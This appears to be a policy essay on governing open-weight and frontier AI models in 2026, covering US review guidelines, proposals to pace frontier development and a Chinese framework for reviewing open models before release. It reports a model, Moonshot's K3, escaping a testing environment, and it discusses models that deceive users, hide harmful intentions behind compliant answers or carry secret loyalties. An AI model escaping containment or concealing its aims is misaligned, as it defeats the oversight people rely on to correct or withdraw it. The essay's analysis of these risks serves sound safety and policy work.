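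The US government decided not to restrict open weights for now. Its new guidelines applied only to closed American models with leading hacking capabilities, which developers would voluntarily submit for testing before release, according to Ramkumar (2026) in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The guidelines explicitly avoid restricting open models after release and leave the treatment of Chinese models unresolved, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the government hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

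Judged by reversibility alone, the government's policy is backwards, because it tests closed models, which companies can correct or withdraw, and exempts American open models, which nobody can recall. The best defence of the exemption is that open models usually lag behind closed ones, so tests of the leading closed models show which dangers are coming. But those tests can't reveal a flaw peculiar to an open model, and testing hacking ability reveals little about alignment in either kind.

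### Waiting before imposing a ban

Scott Alexander thinks open weights probably won't last, but he opposes working toward a ban now, largely for political reasons. He thinks the coalition for open weights is strong and convinced that it is right, so people worried about AI takeover would use up their goodwill and still lose. He would state his prediction honestly and let governments respond after a first, smaller disaster. He doesn't sell AI models, though he does want to protect the influence of a movement he belongs to.

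He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He sees little downside in giving defenders a chance to show that they can cope with criminals who have the same AI.

If governments wait to ban open weights, as Alexander argues they can, they could still ban new open models after a disaster, but the model that caused it would remain on many people's machines. That may be tolerable if the first disaster is a costly hack and the ban stops far more dangerous models, but not if a model already in circulation can cause a catastrophe once someone learns how to use it. Alexander explicitly excludes a superintelligent takeover from the dangers people can wait to address, so his argument supports postponing a ban on open weights, but not alignment research or rules for frontier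 models.

### A speed limit for the leaders

By the autumn, attention had moved from who could download a model to how fast the leading companies should build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster depend on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they are willing or required to hold a system back. He rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

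His November plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government might be able to block training or releases. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this waiting period.

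This wait of 60 to 90 days would matter most if AI research became very fast. If capability were doubling every month, the wait would delay two or three doublings, so the next system would be a quarter to an eighth as capable as it could have been by then. Outside evaluators would have time to look for misalignment before the model could pass a flaw or secret loyalty to its successor. If the company also gave the public access during the wait, insiders would have a smaller lead.

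The plan would have less effect on developers outside the law's reach. If American companies waited while Chinese ones didn't, open models might catch up. That would reduce concentration but shorten the warning time that comes from followers lagging behind. A government with the power to stop training could also use that power against developers that refused to help an unlawful president. For the plan to reduce the danger of a coup as well as misalignment, courts or an independent agency would have to control that power.

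David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves. He had already written in July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and cheap open models help the kind of start-ups venture capitalists fund.

The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that a large company can bear more easily than a small one. A compulsory wait, however, sets the leaders back most, because they have the most capable models to use for research. Exempting weaker models would protect most start-ups and universities, but not a small company that had nearly reached the frontier. An incumbent would most like to delay that company, which may also be the least prepared to make a dangerous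 system safe. Knowing who profits from a rule doesn't settle which of these two concerns matters more.

### Would a safety review catch a misaligned open model?

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, released a six-stage framework for deciding which open models are safe to publish. It is the most detailed attempt to do this. The framework gives Z.ai a way to keep publishing its best models, so the company has an interest in a review it can pass.

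The first stage, risk identification, covers misuse and accidents. Criminals can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered version, and well-meaning users can accidentally weaken safeguards when they retrain a model. A flaw in a popular model can spread to many products, and the makers of those products may never install the fix. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than a closed release would.

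The next decision is where to set risk thresholds, which consist of "yellow lines" for stronger precautions and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. Where they lie depends on the conditions in which people use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. An open model should cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't restrict it later. A model that is too risky now could become acceptable once hospitals and software companies have better defences.

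In the third stage, risk analysis, developers start before training by estimating how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, testers with full access fine-tune or edit the model to find the most harm a well-equipped attacker could do with it. They also compare it with existing tools, since a model that can only do what those tools already do adds little risk. After release, developers can look for altered versions on public sites and watch for abuse of similar closed models, but they can't see what people do with the model on their own machines.

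The fourth stage, risk evaluation, uses the results to place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release green models with ordinary precautions. They need to restrict yellow models or release them gradually, and keep red ones unpublished while reassessing them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 gradually in August. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through an interface, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its evaluations. Under the framework, developers should also review their whole series of releases, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

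Risk mitigation, the fifth stage, relies mostly on what developers do before publication. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to be one of the most durable methods, though users can still give the model that information later. Making a trained model forget the material is less reliable, and researchers have undone some of the best methods for this by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filters that screen requests and answers prevent some accidents, but anyone with the weights can switch them off.

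The last stage is governance. Developers should have review committees and emergency plans, and the companies that modify or host their models need procedures too. It is still unsettled who is responsible for harm done with an altered model.

Most of these tests would detect potential for misuse by drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. A test for misalignment has to find out what the model would do when nobody asks it to cause harm. A model could have no unusual knowledge of viruses or hacking and still deceive its users, or have a secret loyalty that nobody triggers during the review. Full access to the weights would help investigators look for these problems, but the framework includes no specific test that would show the model's aims.

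The paper does take some account of misalignment. Its red lines, borrowed from a more general framework, include loss of control, and it warns in its governance section that a model may form a harmful intention while its visible answers remain compliant. The paper asks developers to disclose whether they monitor the model's full reasoning or only its final output. Disclosure helps others judge the evidence, but it doesn't require a developer to find the problem before publishing.

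Leaving loss of control out of the first stage is also hard to justify. Retraining can make a downloaded model misaligned, and the original developer can't withdraw a misaligned model that is already public. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that Moonshot's open model K3 had escaped from a testing environment. OpenAI's closed models had done something similar the month before, so K3's reported escape doesn't show that open models are more likely to misbehave. But Moonshot couldn't shut K3 down everywhere, as OpenAI could with its own models.

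*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published in Just Security, proposes requiring tests for loss of human control, hacking and biological weapons before any model can be sold in the United States. For open models, testers would also need to repeat the alignment tests after typical retraining and after connecting the model to tools. Passing still wouldn't prove that a model was aligned. If a model close to the frontier passed, it would be safer to offer it first through an interface, where its developer could still withdraw it, and to release the weights after outside researchers had studied it and stronger systems were available to defend against it.
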